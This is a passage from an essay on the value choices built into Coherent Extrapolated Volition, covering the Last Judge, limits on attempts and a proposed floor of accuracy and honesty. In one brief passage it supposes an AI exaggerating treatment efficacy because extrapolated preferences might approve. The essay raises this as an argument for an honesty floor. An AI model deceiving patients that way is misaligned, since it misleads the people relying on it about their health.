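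Flint also shows how a designer's beliefs could enter as information. He imagines researchers who believe in astrology and build a simulated world where people can live for ages and grow wise. They adjust the simulation until it matches what they think is common sense, so the planets in it control people's lives. The people inside study their world carefully and conclude that astrology is true.

Other choices about information are less obviously mistaken. Yudkowsky thought the AI might leave out some of the ways people influence one another, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show. He meant the extrapolated people to judge which influences to leave out, but they will already have grown up under some influences, and the programmers have to choose the first set. He also worried that if the AI must avoid simulating anyone in enough detail to create a conscious person, it might be unable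 to predict what people would decide about which simulations are conscious.

Arbital accepts that even "know more" seems complicated and value-laden. It suggests first building an AI that works out what people mean by their instructions, and then telling that AI to carry out CEV. Flint replies that this works only if the programmers mean something definite. If they have no idea what makes an extrapolation wise, the AI will find no answer when it examines their thoughts.

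One reader answered that handing a problem to a better process can still be progress. We may know more about learning people's values than about writing them down, and more about judging such learning than about designing it. That seems right, and is a good reason to prefer CEV to a list of goals. But, as Flint argued, each step still needs some good judgement from the people who set it up.

### Can the procedure correct its own starting point?

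Yudkowsky relied heavily on the first procedure's ability to rewrite itself into a second one if extrapolated humanity would prefer it. He therefore refused to include a bill of rights in the first. He expected the second procedure to have a bill of rights, but thought that if he listed ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

Self-rewriting removes a mistake only if the first procedure allows people to remove it. Suppose six of the ten residents want majority voting and the other four want to require unanimity. If the village starts with majority voting, the six vote to keep it. If it starts with unanimity, the four block any change. The residents and their wishes are the same in both cases, so which rule lasts depends only on which came first.

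Yudkowsky anticipated that different starting procedures might settle on different endpoints, each best by its own standard. The AI could survey the possible starting points to see whether one endpoint stood out. If several were satisfactory and none stood out, he was content with any that was a nice place to live.

That is reasonable if everyone would find all the endpoints nice, but some endpoints may suit some people much better than they suit other people. A critic of CEV gave the example of how much agreement the AI requires before it acts. If it requires too much, a few people who think death is good for us could stop everyone else from living longer, and if it requires too little, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1%. The extrapolated people can't choose the level of agreement in the first round, because the AI needs a level before it can tell what they have chosen.

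Yudkowsky made one such choice deliberately when he started with a procedure that produces a single answer for humanity instead of one that gives each person their own wish. He reasoned that humanity could later vote to let individuals go their own way, but separate individuals could not rewrite the whole arrangement. He conceded that if libertarians are right, he was wrong to allow any coercion at all, even for this reason. The choice therefore reflects a value of his, that keeping options open is better than protecting individual rights from the start. Many people would share this value, but a strict libertarian would not.

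He also pointed out that everything affects the future. A bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the fate of humanity, and so might a webcomic or the random numbers the AI may need to get started. But a programmer who sets the required level of agreement may have a very good idea of whom it will help, whereas nobody can use the bird to get what they want.

### The Last Judge and the limit of three attempts

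The programmers' values can enter one last time, when the AI has an answer. Yudkowsky suggested that they might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. In his proposal, the programmers have no right to adjust the result, but they can always refuse to run it.

The judge's job would be difficult. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He was sure that even a very good future would contain something to horrify us. Rejecting every shocking future would give the past a veto over the future, so the judge would have to accept some of them and still catch those caused by a programming error.

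Arbital describes the same dilemma with ancient Greeks who have built such an AI. If they look at the result, they may reject it because nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, a flaw in the design may turn their world into paperclips. One suggestion is to have a single volunteer look at the result in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer rejects it. The programmers would learn whether the volunteer had rejected the result, but not what was in it.

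A single refusal gives the judge little control over what happens instead. Repeated refusals give more, because the programmers can keep changing the procedure until they get something they like. Yudkowsky thought they should be allowed about three attempts, which he described as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing among 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities takes n bits, so choosing one of three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Choosing one of sixteen would take 4 bits, and he said programmers should be extremely reluctant to make that many attempts.

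More attempts give the programmers a better chance of getting the future they secretly want. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 16 chance of producing that future, their chance of getting it is about 6% with one attempt, 18% with three, and 64% with sixteen.

However, this counts only the influence from rejecting results. The five choices about the field, with two settings each, allow 2⁵ = 32 procedures, so a designer who could predict all the results would have up to 5 bits of influence before the first attempt. The later attempts needn't be random either. If CEV failed, Yudkowsky would have considered extrapolating an idealised human with a push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Somebody would have to decide who is nice, and that decision could matter far more than two extra attempts.

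Stopping isn't neutral either. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would be no worse off if the programmers said no, but he also expected somebody else's careless AI to kill everyone eventually. He admitted that carrying on after three attempts, despite accusations of rigging, might be better than letting humanity perish.

### A floor beneath people's wishes

Some designers would prefer to build in a few values openly. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that AI should have a fixed floor that nobody's preferences can override. The AI should aim for competence, which means actually solving the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, it can adapt to people's different values.

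Kazeev and Phan mainly criticise AI that follows the preferences people have now. In one survey, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt reported that getting a job through personal connections was common. Kazeev and Phan see using connections as a sensible response to bad institutions, but they think an AI that helped everyone do it would make those institutions harder to change.

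They prefer CEV's idealised wishes to present ones, but they object that CEV still makes everything depend on what people would want. They point out that CEV already requires accuracy and competence, since an AI needs both to work out what people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster". Honesty is less secure under CEV. Patients who are overconfident in a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so extrapolated humanity might approve of an AI that exaggerates how well treatments work. The fixed floor allows the AI to choose its words kindly but forbids it to lie, whatever extrapolated humanity would want.

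Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of their floor comes from some tradition, but they answer that each part of the floor has a standard outside people's preferences. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on what the AI believes, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everybody.

This is convincing for accuracy, and it works for competence when one user has a clear goal. When a village has to decide what the field is for, there is no agreed goal to measure competence against. Even with honesty, somebody has to decide how strict the standard should be. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and they describe how strictly to enforce the standard as a compromise with what users will tolerate.

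The floor also settles fewer moral questions than they suggest. They note that parents can legally hit their children in more than 130 countries and territories, although this harms the children. An accurate AI would tell parents about the harm. But whether hitting them is still morally acceptable is a question about values, and an AI could give either answer without breaking the law or saying anything false.

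Yudkowsky would probably count the floor as another list of rules that the designers might have got wrong. Kazeev and Phan partly answer this by wanting designers to publish the floor, explain it and let affected people challenge it. The great advantage of a published floor is that everyone can see which values the designers put in. But the floor would not affect the choice between a temple and a reserve, because Kazeev and Phan treat growth against conservation as a legitimate disagreement. The designer of a CEV with a floor would still have to make all five choices about the field.

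### Choosing a procedure and favouring an outcome

Arbital argues that people can agree on a procedure without favouring a result. In its example, two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron, and one's figure is a million times the other's. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, and a figure halfway between would annoy them both. But they can agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple theories, and let it find the answer.

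The comparison is strong for the two wells, because well A is either contaminated or it isn't, but weaker for the field. The electron has a mass whatever method the scientists use, and a bad method will eventually conflict with the evidence. But there may be no fact about what the village should do with the field beyond what some extrapolation would produce. If so, the choice of extrapolation partly decides the answer.

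Even so, a designer who includes the children because they will live with the result differs from one who includes them because the children want the reserve. The first would still include them if they wanted the temple. That is a useful test of a designer's motives, and it is easier to pass if the designer commits to the procedure before anyone can predict the result. But even a designer with perfect motives may pick a procedure that decides the matter, and people who would have done better under another procedure can reasonably ask for more than an assurance that nobody intended that outcome.

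Baum therefore thinks that designers can't justify these systems by saying that they are keeping their own ethics out. He also sees a problem for people who defend them by saying that crowds are wise. To show that a crowd gives better results, you need some standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and then you are relying on your own values again. Designers may not even notice that they are making such choices. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that research on aligning AI with human values often combines people's values only implicitly or indirectly. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth.)

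Committing to a procedure early has a disadvantage too, because other people can exploit it. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias an AI by manipulating a society's combined values. According to GCRI's summary, they could do this through standing, measurement or aggregation. A temple supporter who knew that the AI would count every resident might move a dozen cousins into the village just before the count.

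As with the order of arguments, the AI could reduce the influence of these choices by trying many settings and acting only where they all give the same answer. With the contaminated well, the AI would choose B whether or not it included the children, reflected for fifty years or added up the strength of people's wishes. The extrapolator's values hardly matter there, because everyone wants clean water. With the field, different settings give different answers, so the AI would have to leave it alone, which would suit anyone who already liked it as it was.
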